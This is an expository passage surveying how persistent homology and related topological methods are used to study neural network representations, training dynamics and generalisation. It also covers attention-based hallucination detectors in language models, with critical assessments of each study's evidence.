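Now cos u, sin u, cos v and sin v all matter. If there are at least four neurons with sufficiently varied phases, the points form a torus, with one circle for *a* and one for *b*. The clock's circle cannot appear at this stage because the formula contains no product of a term in *a* and a term in *b*.

In practice, the phases are rarely exactly equal. If φ and ψ differ by 2δ, the formula gains terms in cos u − cos v and sin u − sin v, multiplied by sin δ. A small mismatch therefore gives a torus squashed almost flat, which looks like a disc for most joining distances.

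A neuron with equal phases reaches its highest value where *a* = *b*. Across hundreds of trained networks with one hidden layer, these peaks were concentrated near *a* = *b* in both transformer designs and in the vector-adding design, but widely spread in the design that joins the vectors. Principal components are the perpendicular directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. In example networks, two components captured over 99% of the variance for the first three designs, while the fourth needed four components with about 25% each. The examples included a "clock" and a "pizza" network released by Zhong and colleagues, which both formed discs.

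### What persistent homology added

The analysis up to this point used algebra and principal components. But the simple formula describes only the first layer, and inspecting plots by eye is impractical for many networks. Persistent homology made it possible to classify deeper layers and output scores automatically. This analysis used 100 random seeds for each model at depths of one, two and three layers.

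In the first layer, the vector-adding network and both transformers mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, while the network that joins the vectors had those of a torus. From the second layer on, the vector-adding network and the transformers had the Betti numbers of either a disc or a circle, and the vector-joining network had those of a circle. The two transformers had nearly identical results at every depth, though the one with learned attention had fewer discs in later layers.

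Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the two attention designs learn equivalent representations and use the same algorithm. They placed the fourth design in the same family because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc.

The evidence that both transformers start with a disc is strong, but the measurements do not fully support the claim about the whole algorithm. The circle in the output scores is weak evidence, since any algorithm that gives the right answer would tend to arrange its outputs by the sum. The two designs also differ on gradient symmetricity, Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether a score responds in the same way to changes in either input. The statistical distance between them on this measure is 0.77, compared with 0.97 between learned attention and plain vector addition. Some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention network also contain an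 extra term that depends on *a* + *b*, which equal phases alone would not produce.

Every disc in the output scores that the authors checked by hand was a circle whose hole was too small for persistent homology to find. The pizza formula shows how this can happen. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, and the factor |cos((u − v)/2)| never falls below 0.027. For one frequency, the points therefore fill a ring whose hole is only 2.7% as wide as the ring. If the outer radius is 1, triangles cover this hole at a joining distance of about 0.05, whereas a circle of radius 1 keeps its loop until about 1.73. The first-layer "disc" has a hole of the same relative size, so whether to call it a disc or a circle depends on how large a hole has to be to count.

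### Circles of days and months in language models

In language models, researchers have found circles mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It converts an activation x into coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

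‖x − Dz‖² + λS(z)

where S(z) grows with the number or size of the non-zero coefficients, and λ sets how heavily this counts against accuracy. Researchers often hope that each direction will stand for one concept.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one direction to represent them. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along principal components. The days of the week appeared in calendar order around one circle, and the months of the year around another.

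Two unrelated one-dimensional features can also spread points across a plane, so the researchers rotated the axes through many angles and estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates at each angle. If the mutual information falls close to zero at some angle, the feature splits into two independent ones. This doesn't happen for a circle, because each coordinate restricts the other to two values at every angle. The researchers found these circles using sparse autoencoders, principal components and mutual information, without persistent homology.

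Engels and colleagues then moved activations around the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which changed the models' answers to calendar questions in predictable ways. They concluded that the models compute with these circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

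Their evidence came from transplanting parts of activations between prompts. Moving the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Over 60% of transplants from questions about months into addition problems produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that carry out the addition at layer 18, but the answer's circle cannot be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. The circles at layer 18 instead have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic.

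Both findings can be true. Moving an activation around the circle can change the starting month, which would change the answer however the model then adds. The experiment shows that the model uses an activation's position on the circle, but not that it adds by rotating around it.

### Whether the circle is continuous

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation towards the neighbouring day, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by fitting a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average activations. When they moved activations at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B around the curve in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

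They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle, along a direction from late to early, changed it by one to two hours.
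- **Uncertainty.** Sentences that were undecided between two days moved activations inwards, towards the centre, and left them close to one day's direction.
- **Ordinary text.** Context mostly shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, 32,799 excerpts from web pages formed seven separate clusters.

This is good evidence against reading the gaps as times of day, but it covers only weekdays, which are already separate words. The step-like response is weaker evidence by itself because it partly reflects the model's scores for the weekday names.

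A barcode could help here if the analyst checks the joining distance at which the loop appears. That distance is about 0.87 for seven tight, equally spaced clusters on a circle of radius 1, and near zero for a densely filled circle. At a joining distance of 1, both have one loop, so the Betti number is the same for both. The Betti number also does not reflect bending. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the months trace a wave in a third direction as they go around, which does not affect the loop count.

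### Curved concepts and sparse autoencoders

A ring of days is an example of a concept manifold, a curved set of activations along which the value of a concept changes. Each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is straight, so representing a curved concept takes several of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to represent the curve. A small fixed group of directions can span the space containing the whole curve, or many directions can each cover a short stretch of it.

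Five types of sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B represented curves with an inefficient mixture of directions. Rebuilding a curve took far more directions than the number of dimensions it occupied, and many of the directions overlapped. For calendar years, some directions responded to the final digit, so they became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. The full reconstruction preserves the geometry, but someone reading the dictionary one direction at a time would not see it.

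This could also waste the dictionary's capacity. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a plain circle and found that the training loss kept falling as dozens of directions covered ever shorter arcs. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so much of the dictionary that 100 million directions captured only 3 million features. But when the toy data also varied in distance from the centre, adding directions soon stopped reducing the loss. The researchers could not determine which case applies to real models.

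Researchers have to find the directions that belong to a curve before they can recover it. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping directions for colours, days and temperature. Grouping by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping by patterns of activity worked better, including which directions tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Using a statistical model of those patterns, they also found a curve they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

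Persistent homology could check the shape of a curve recovered this way, but only after the right group of directions has been identified. Bhalla and colleagues call their grouping method an unreliable workaround, because many directions respond to more than one concept, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

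## Comparing layers, models and stages of training by topology

For modular addition, researchers could use algebra to predict which shapes to look for. They have no such prediction for most layers of most networks, but they can still ask whether two layers, two models or two stages of training arrange the same inputs in the same way. One obvious method is to compute a barcode for each and measure the distance between the barcodes, but two very different arrangements can have the same barcode because it does not record which input each point came from.

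### Representation Topology Divergence

Suppose a network processes photographs of a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. One layer groups them by species, with a distance of 1 within a species and 10 between species. A later layer groups them by colour, with a distance of 1 within a colour and 10 between colours. Both layers have no loops and three finite zero-dimensional bars, of lengths 1, 1 and 10, so the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is zero.

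Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, proposed a measure, RTD, that keeps track of which point is which.

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation. Divide each table of distances by its 90th percentile to reduce differences of scale.
2. Make a combined table that takes the smaller of the two distances for each pair.
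3. Increase the joining distance. The combined table connects inputs at least as early as the first representation does. Each delay between the two gives a bar, and differences in loops give bars too.
4. Add up the lengths of the bars. Swap the two representations, repeat, and average the results.

By default, the calculation uses ten random subsets of 500 inputs, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

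A faster version, RTD-lite, uses only the pieces. In each direction, the divergence is the length of one representation's minimum spanning tree minus the length of the combined table's tree. For the photographs, each layer's tree has length 12. In the combined table, steps of length 1 connect all four animals, so its tree has length 3 and the divergence is 9 (leaving out the rescaling, which is the same for both layers).

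The usual alternative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It subtracts the average activation from each representation and records the dot product of every pair of inputs in a table. If the two tables are K and L, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Identical representations have a CKA score of 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging one of them doesn't change the score. The two layers of photographs score about 0.01, so CKA also detects that difference.

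CKA is less sensitive to other changes. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, compared a single cluster of 300 points with versions split into two to twelve clusters. CKA hardly changed with the number of clusters, while the difference measured by their own topological scores grew. This counts against CKA only if more clusters should mean a larger difference.

A more useful test is whether the score reflects what models do. Ballester and colleagues report that RTD between trained networks correlated well with how much the networks' predictions disagreed, but say this relationship needs further experiments.

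### Making the scores comparable

The two directions of RTD can give very different results. If one matches the corners of the unit square with those of the 1-by-3 rectangle and skips the rescaling, every distance in the square is at most the corresponding distance in the rectangle, so the combined table is the same as the square's. RTD-lite is then 0 starting from the square and 2 starting from the rectangle.

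Wang and Hu found such gaps in their cluster test, where the two directions of RTD differed by 13.1 for two clusters and 7.7 for twelve. RTD-lite ranked the arrangements in the wrong order. Their symmetric version compares the table of smaller distances with the table of larger ones, so it does not depend on direction. But the total still grows with the number of inputs, and a few unusual pairs can dominate it.

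They therefore also proposed a normalised score, NTS. One variant takes every pair of inputs joined by an edge in either representation's minimum spanning tree, ranks these pairs by distance in each representation, and computes the correlation between the rankings, which lies between −1 and 1. The photographs score −1 if ties go to the pair listed first, because the close pairs in one layer are the distant pairs in the other. Two representations score 1 if their rankings match, even if their layouts differ. The score also ignores loops.

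Wang and Hu compared the layers of ten small image classifiers on 5,000 images. CKA and NTS both gave neighbouring layers the highest similarity. The symmetric divergence was irregular and could place layer 1 closer than layer 4 to layer 8. Only the topological scores showed a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which averages over image positions.

Wang and Hu also compared 17 language models. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs outside the Llama family, while NTS scores were more spread out. A DeepSeek model scored as similar to the Qwen family, from which its developers had derived it, on NTS but not on CKA. Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. They used layer 6 because it separated the models best, and they standardised the activations before computing NTS.

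### Following holes from layer to layer

Zigzag persistence tracks holes through a whole stack of layers. An ordinary filtration only gains simplices, but from one layer to the next some inputs move together and others move apart. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, handled this by placing the simplices that two neighbouring layers share between them:

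K₁ ⊇ K₁∩K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂∩K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

Here K₁ is the complex for layer 1, and so on. The inclusions alternate in direction, which gives the method its name. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same method to models that process both images and text, cites a theorem that the holes in such a sequence still divide uniquely into bars. Each bar runs from one layer to another instead of from one distance to another.

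Suppose prompts A, B, C and D form a ring in one layer. In the next layer, C and D are no longer neighbours, but both are neighbours of a fifth prompt, E. Each layer has one loop, so β₁ stays the same. But the links the two layers share, A–B, B–C and D–A, form an open path, so one bar ends and another begins.

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, each with 32 layers. They used 16 sets of 500 prompts, represented each prompt by its last token's activation, and linked it to its four nearest neighbours. They chose four because it gave the most holes. The loops suggested four phases:

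- In the early layers, many loops appear and soon vanish, so the prompts' relative positions change quickly.
- In the middle layers, new loops tend to last, so the arrangement is more stable.
- After that, fewer loops appear and most changes are brief.
- In the last two or three layers, many new loops appear as the model prepares its output.

To test this reading, the researchers removed five neighbouring layers at a time and measured accuracy on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Accuracy fell close to chance when they removed early layers, fell much less when they removed layers after the middle, and fell more again when they removed late layers. They then used the persistence of short-lived loops to choose which layers to cut. For comparison, they cut the same number of layers using two existing measures of layer similarity, which both selected the same layers.

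| Model | MMLU: uncut / zigzag / similarity | HellaSwag: uncut / zigzag / similarity | Winogrande: uncut / zigzag / similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

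The figures are percentages of correct answers. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. The zigzag method did better in five comparisons, worse in three and the same in three. Its only large win was on MMLU with Mistral, and it clearly lost on the same test with Llama 2. On this evidence, zigzag persistence describes more fully how prompts move, but it is not clearly better than a simple similarity score for choosing layers.

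### Connecting clusters to labels

None of these methods shows which inputs make up a cluster. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, keep that information by tracking the pieces of the point cloud along with the class label of every point. They acknowledge that the underlying calculation is equivalent to single-linkage clustering. What they add is a set of linked diagrams and two scores. For N points, clusters Cₖ and true classes Tⱼ,

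purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|

homogeneity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|

HOLE selects the joining distance that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. Purity is low when clusters mix classes, and homogeneity is low when classes are split across clusters.

Athreya and Rosen applied it to a vision transformer and 200 images, 20 from each of ten classes. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33.

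The selection rule probably exaggerates how sudden this change is. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 10/200, or 0.05, which gives a combined score of 0.715. A grouping with purity 0.6 and homogeneity 0.9 scores only 0.69. A layer that grouped its classes that well would therefore still get a reported homogeneity of 0.05.

HOLE also showed changes after quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. In the earlier analysis, the original model scored 0.77 and 0.87 at these layers, which is 0.06 and 0.02 higher than here. These differences are smaller than the drops after quantisation, but large enough to make the size of the effect uncertain.

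### Barcodes during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, from June 2026, is the main recent evidence on how barcodes change as a language model learns. The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini-3.8B and Mistral-7B on responses that people had preferred for helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture of the two. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Training lasted 300 or 400 steps, and the researchers took additional measurements every five steps at the start.

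The researchers measured the speed of topological change by the Wasserstein distance between the loop barcodes of consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). In all four models, the speed rose, peaked and fell early in training. The peak came at step 15 or 20 for Gemma and at step 5 or 10 for Phi-3 and Mistral. To check that this was not chance, they shuffled the order of the checkpoints. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal, the share of change in the first third of training was significantly higher in the original order than in the shuffled sequences. The same pattern appeared when they retested three of the models with three random seeds each.

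The evidence that different training goals leave different topological traces is much weaker. With three seeds for each goal, a permutation test on the early period found no detectable difference (p = 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral). The claimed differences at the end of training come from one run per goal, so ordinary variation between runs could explain them. The persistent entropy of the pieces fell in the three base models and rose in Phi-3, the only model that was already instruction-tuned. The researchers attribute the difference to the starting state, but with only one such model, it could equally reflect something else about Phi-3.

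Three simpler measurements also showed the early burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. In Gemma, the first two had settled by about step 35, while the loop barcodes kept changing. This suggests that the barcodes contain extra information, though not necessarily information the model uses. A random Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions produced about 238 loops. Its pieces had a persistent entropy of 5.07, which is close to the values after fine-tuning and is the maximum possible for 160 points (ln 159). Entropy alone therefore hardly distinguishes the models' activations from noise.

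Topology also gave little advance warning of changes in behaviour. In five of nine runs, topological change peaked five steps before output change, the smallest gap the measurements could detect. In the other four, both peaked at the same checkpoint. Refusals of harmful prompts stayed at about 2–3% in the base models despite their internal changes, and reached 8–40% in Phi-3.

### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

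Topology can also describe a network's weights, with no inputs at all. Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, treated each layer as a graph whose edges link every input neuron to every output neuron. They took the absolute value of each weight, divided it by the largest in the network, and added edges from strongest to weakest. The edges that merge pieces form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the minimum spanning tree for distances. If their weights are w₁, …, wₘ, the layer's neural persistence is

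NP = √[(1 − w₁)² + … + (1 − wₘ)²]

Dividing by the largest possible value makes layers of different sizes comparable, and averaging over layers gives a score for the network.

In this example, both layers have two inputs, three outputs and the same six weights.

| Weights from input 1 | Weights from input 2 | Weights in the tree | NP before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.83 |
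| 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.37 |

In the first layer, all the large weights go to two outputs. The edge with weight 0.7 would close a circuit, so the tree reaches the third output through an edge with weight 0.2. Neural persistence is therefore higher when large weights are concentrated on a few neurons.

Rieck and colleagues proposed stopping training when neural persistence stops growing. They reported accuracies comparable to those from the usual method of monitoring the error on validation data held back from training.

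*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) showed that neural persistence depends mostly on how much the weights vary and how concentrated the large ones are. In single-layer networks, the logarithm of the weights' variance explained about 99% of the variation in neural persistence within each data set.

They then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their variance but destroys any pattern in their positions. This changed neural persistence a lot in single-layer networks. In deeper networks, shuffling the later layers mostly changed it by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different random start. Statistical tests showed no effect of shuffling in any layer beyond the first. For those layers, neural persistence therefore provides little information beyond the variance. When they based the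 stopping rule on variance instead, training ran two epochs (passes through the data) longer on average, with slightly better test accuracy.

Deep graph persistence, proposed as a replacement for neural persistence, standardises the weights in each layer and considers paths through the whole network. A path's strength is that of its weakest weight. The method finds the strongest path for each pair of input and output, then computes neural persistence from the resulting table. This removed the link with variance but did not produce a better stopping rule.

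A version that multiplies weights by activations was more useful for detecting corrupted images. With batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, it detected 26% of cases with blacked-out pixels, compared with 16% for an earlier method based on neural persistence. Both methods detected only about 1% of cases with blur.

### The dimension of a training path

A network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per weight. Each training step moves this point, so training traces a path. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal et al., 2021) proposes that the dimension of this path predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data.

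They estimated the dimension from minimum spanning trees. If n points fill a d-dimensional shape evenly, neighbours are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. A tree with about n edges then has a total length proportional to

n × n^(−1/d) = n^(1 − 1/d)

The slope of the logarithm of tree length plotted against the logarithm of n is m = 1 − 1/d, so d = 1/(1 − m). Points along a line segment give a slope of 0 and a dimension of 1, while points filling a square give a slope of 1/2 and a dimension of 2. Paths can also have dimensions between whole numbers, as fractals do.

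The formal version is called the persistent-homology dimension. Each edge length is raised to a power α, and the results are added. The dimension is the smallest α above which this sum stays bounded, no matter how many points are taken from the shape. It equals the upper box-counting dimension, a standard measure of fractals. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) uses this equality and extends the method to distances that depend on the training data.

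Real training takes a finite number of steps, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. The slope is still measurable, but the theorems that relate dimension to generalisation do not apply to it.

The experimental evidence is also doubtful. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that training settings confound the reported correlation. For example, changing the learning rate can affect both the dimension and the generalisation gap, so the two can be correlated even if neither gives further information about the other. The dimension also failed to predict generalisation for networks that started from poor initial weights.

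Andreeva and colleagues report results consistent with this. They trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes (the number of examples used in each step), then measured Kendall's rank correlation between the dimension and the generalisation gap, both overall and while varying one setting at a time. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the overall correlation was 0.61, but it was 0.93 when only the learning rate varied and −0.67 when only the batch size did.

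Their proposed repair is to use the length of the minimum spanning tree itself, which is meaningful for a finite path. They also tested positive magnitude, which roughly counts how many distinct points a path contains at a chosen scale. It gives each point *a* a weight β(a) such that, for every *a*,

Σ_b e^(−s·ρ(a,b)) β(b) = 1

where ρ is the distance and s sets the scale, then adds up the positive weights. Two points that nearly coincide have a total close to 1, and two distant points have a total close to 2.

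| Measure and distance | ViT: learning rate varies | ViT: batch size varies | Swin: learning rate varies | Swin: batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, from losses | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.69 | −0.47 |
| Tree length, from losses | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Positive magnitude, from losses | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Tree length, Euclidean | 0.95 | −0.31 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers, trained here on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 respectively. The distance "from losses" is the average change in the loss on individual training examples between two points on the path. With this distance, both new measures correlate positively with the gap regardless of which setting varies. But the choice of distance matters as much as the choice of measure, because Euclidean tree length still fails for ViT when the batch size changes. The loss-based tree length also partly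 reflects how much the losses fluctuate from step to step, which one could measure without topology.

Andreeva and colleagues proved upper limits on the generalisation gap for both measures that hold for finite training paths. Each limit includes a mutual-information term that measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. The researchers know of no way to compute that term for networks of this size, so the theorem cannot yet give a numerical limit on the gap for a real network. Their experiments covered vision transformers and graph networks, and left large language models to future work.

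## Detecting manipulated inputs and unsupported answers

Researchers can turn a barcode summary into a warning signal by setting a threshold on it, or training a classifier on it, to separate good cases from bad ones. They usually score the signal by its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A signal can score well even if no one knows what in the model produces it, so a high score does not show that the signal explains anything.

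### Attention as a graph

Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving answers that are false or that the documents in the prompt do not support. Several detectors use attention weights to find these answers. They build a graph for each attention head in each layer, with the tokens of the prompt and answer as nodes. The edge between two tokens has a length of 1 minus the attention weight between them, so a weight of 0.9 gives a short edge of 0.1. Each pair of tokens has only one weight because a token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

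*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) introduces TOHA, which detects hallucinations in answers that should be based on supplied documents.

1. Run the prompt and the answer through the model and build a graph for each head.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero, which turns the prompt into a single piece.
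3. Add up the finite zero-dimensional bars. Because these are the edges of a minimum spanning tree, the sum is the smallest total length that attaches every answer token to the prompt. Divide it by the number of answer tokens.
4. Take a small set of labelled answers, 100 in the main experiments. For each head, subtract the average score of the supported answers from that of the unsupported ones, and rank the heads by the difference.
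5. Average the scores of the top-ranked heads, using whichever number of heads, up to ten, gives the best ROC AUC on the labelled set.

Suppose the prompt has tokens A and B and the answer has tokens C and D. In one head, C attends to B with weight 0.8, and D attends to A with weight 0.7. If all other edges are longer, the score is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. With a different answer, C attends to each prompt token with weight 0.3, while D attends to C with weight 0.6 and to each prompt token with weight 0.1. C then joins the prompt at 0.7 and D joins C at 0.4, so the score is 0.55. The second answer attends more to its own tokens and less to the prompt.

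Step 2 greatly affects performance. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, the ROC AUC on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, fell from about 0.9 to 0.75 for one model and to 0.60 for another.

### TOHA against simpler scores

The table compares TOHA with two alternatives. Maximum entropy uses only the model's uncertainty about its next token. In this comparison, SelfCheckGPT has the model answer 20 more times and checks whether the answers agree. SQuAD tests answering questions about a passage, and XSum tests writing very short summaries.

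| Model | CoQA: TOHA / entropy / SelfCheckGPT | SQuAD: TOHA / entropy / SelfCheckGPT | XSum: TOHA / entropy / SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 / 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.47 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.60 / 0.72 |

For Mistral-7B, TOHA does very well on SQuAD, but plain maximum entropy beats it by 0.05 on XSum. That gap is no larger than the standard deviation of TOHA's score across data splits. On the two newer models, TOHA's advantage is smaller and less consistent. However, it ran about seven times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, even when SelfCheckGPT generated only one extra answer.

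Bazarova and colleagues also trained linear probes for Llama-2-13B on the same number of labelled answers. The probes scored 0.65 on CoQA, 0.78 on SQuAD and 0.58 on XSum, compared with 0.92, 0.88 and 0.66 for TOHA. This is good evidence that TOHA needs few labels. But a hundred examples is very few for a probe with thousands of weights to fit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a probe would do with more.

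### What the TOHA score picks up

The selected heads offer a partial explanation. Many of them are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which match the current tokens to an earlier occurrence in the text and copy from it. Bazarova and colleagues tried using only the four strongest copying heads, which requires no labelled hallucinations. On CoQA, this lowered the ROC AUC from 0.90 to 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.89 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B.

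So TOHA seems to measure, in part, whether the answer copies from its source. That would fit its weaker results on summaries, where a good answer often rephrases the source. If so, an answer copied from the wrong sentence could also look well supported.

In these heads, tokens of hallucinated answers often attend strongly to the first token of the text, where copying heads tend to direct their attention when they find no match. This is puzzling because the first token belongs to the prompt, so a strong link to it lowers the score. The score can rise only if these links are still weaker than the ones a copying head forms when it finds a match.

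Topology may also contribute less to the TOHA score than the name suggests. Linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most always connects the whole answer to the prompt, so the score cannot exceed the average of 1 minus each answer token's strongest attention weight on an earlier token. It can be lower only when a later token attends to some answer token more strongly than that answer token attends to anything before it. The score equals this average in both of the small examples above, and always does for a single-token answer. On one-word answers, TOHA performed worse but still beat chance.

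The average of the strongest weights would thus be a good baseline, and harder to beat than those Bazarova and colleagues chose. They trained classifiers on various features from all heads of Mistral-7B. On CoQA, the prompt-to-answer score reached 0.98, the entropy of the attention weights 0.77, and standard topological features, such as the total bar length of the ordinary graph, 0.69. The gain came from measuring how tightly the answer attaches to the prompt, since barcodes alone did not help much.

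### Loops that last across layers

In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) examine how attention changes with depth. They average the heads in each layer and keep the strongest 10% of the weights as edges. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, they insert a graph containing the edges of both, then use zigzag persistence to follow loops from layer to layer. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, makes the final classification from a persistence image or another summary.

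The headline figures come from the best of several runs. A table in the appendix gives the averages over five random seeds, which are lower. All results in that table use persistence images.

| Test and model | Best run | Average of five runs | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
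| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

FAVA contains passages that people have checked for errors. TruthfulQA and NQ-Open are sets of questions, for which GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. On average, HalluZig outperforms the other methods on FAVA and TruthfulQA, but methods based on the eigenvalues of attention matrices do better on NQ-Open. Persistent entropy was close to chance on a set of summaries (0.51 to 0.53).

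Samaga and colleagues suggest that supported answers produce stable loops that last through many layers, while hallucinations produce many short-lived ones, a sign of "spurious thought loops". In their main experiments, they discard every feature lasting fewer than five layers before classifying the answers, so these experiments cannot confirm the claim about short-lived loops.

Length is another possible explanation. HalluZig does not fill in triangles, so the number of loops in a layer is the number of edges, minus the number of tokens, plus the number of pieces. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and keeping the top tenth gives about 495 edges. If these form a single piece, there are 396 loops. A text of 200 tokens would have about 1,791. Longer texts have far more loops regardless of content. The study does not compare HalluZig with a method based on length.

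### Errors in code, and one model reading another

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, September 2026) presents the newest detector of this kind. It applies the prompt-to-answer comparison to computer programs and counts a program as a hallucination if it fails its tests. It uses both pieces and loops, measures in both directions (answer to prompt and prompt to answer), and adds each token's attention to itself. It then trains a classifier on these features from all heads.

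This study does test program length, which gave a ROC AUC of 0.59 for programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the HumanEval benchmark. The strongest eigenvalue method reached 0.82 and CodeTD 0.86. CodeTD's lead was smaller on BigCodeBench, a more practical benchmark, where it fell behind the eigenvalue method on programs by StarCoder2-7B (0.84 against 0.85).

CodeTD can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. Picking the attempt it rated highest raised DeepSeek-Coder's success rate on HumanEval from 39% to 57%. For Magicoder, which already succeeded 73% of the time, the gain was under two percentage points.

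The classifier performs worse on new material. When trained on the MBPP benchmark and tested on HumanEval, it had a ROC AUC between 0.57 and 0.80 across five models. For two of the models, the average log-probability of the generated tokens, which requires no training, did better. CodeTD also classifies each program as a whole and cannot locate the bug.

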